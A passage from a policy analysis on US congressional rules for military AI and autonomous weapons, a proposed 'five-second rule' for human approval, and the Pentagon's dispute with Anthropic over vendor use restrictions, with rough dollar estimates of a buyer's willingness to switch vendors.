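Congress had made limited progress by the autumn of 2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the first step in July, a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the annual defence bill. The two chambers still had to agree on one text, so the Senate panel's rules were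 not yet law. That same month, the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails in the bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

Some of the proposals would bind in-house models too. Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, because a person with less time than that just rubber-stamps the machine's choice. An inspector could check compliance in a weapon's logs without knowing who made the model. But an operator could comply by waiting five seconds and still approve everything. Approval rates close to 100% would suggest this. The group's other proposal, for Congress to verify AI systems before a contract is awarded, would not cover a model that the military built without a contract.

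### Buyers that reject any private veto

One objection to this drafting is that the Pentagon turned down something close to it. Anthropic had reduced its restrictions to two and couldn't technically enforce either of them on Claude Gov. Hegseth still objected to a company having any say over lawful operations, and no wording can resolve that objection.

The objection can be given a rough dollar value. Under the rewritten contract, the buyer in the example gains $50 million a year by staying instead of switching to a vendor without limits. It will switch if it values freedom from any private limit, however narrow, at more than that. If every vendor kept some limit, the buyer would choose an open-weight model only if it valued that freedom at more than $225 million a year. The Pentagon's leaders may well have valued it that highly, but few other buyers have their budget or their willingness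 to fight over limits.

A buyer that objects to use restrictions in principle may still value predictability. The R Street Institute's *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and the AI Innovation Ecosystem* notes that the Pentagon had publicly said it did not intend to cross either of Anthropic's lines, so they were arguing about whether that assurance would bind it. A buyer that doesn't plan to do what a restriction forbids loses almost nothing by accepting it. It has more to fear from a sudden shutdown or an unannounced change, and a vendor can rule those out while keeping the restriction. The institute, a free-market think tank, adds that lasting commitments make American companies more trustworthy to allies and foreign customers. A vendor might therefore gain from such commitments even if it loses the Pentagon's business.

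Civilian agencies have already returned to Anthropic. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that by late October, after the district court had ruled for the company, the General Services Administration had expanded its agreement to offer federal agencies 40% off usage of Claude models with no minimum purchase. This is only mild evidence that a government's hostility to vendors' use restrictions can be confined to military work, because civilian agencies rarely want autonomous weapons and the discount may have mattered more than any contract term.

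If a buyer won't accept a limit set by a vendor, the vendor's best remaining option is probably to ask lawmakers to set one. Hegseth and his defenders would find it much harder to object to a statute, because they want elected officials and the law to set the limits.
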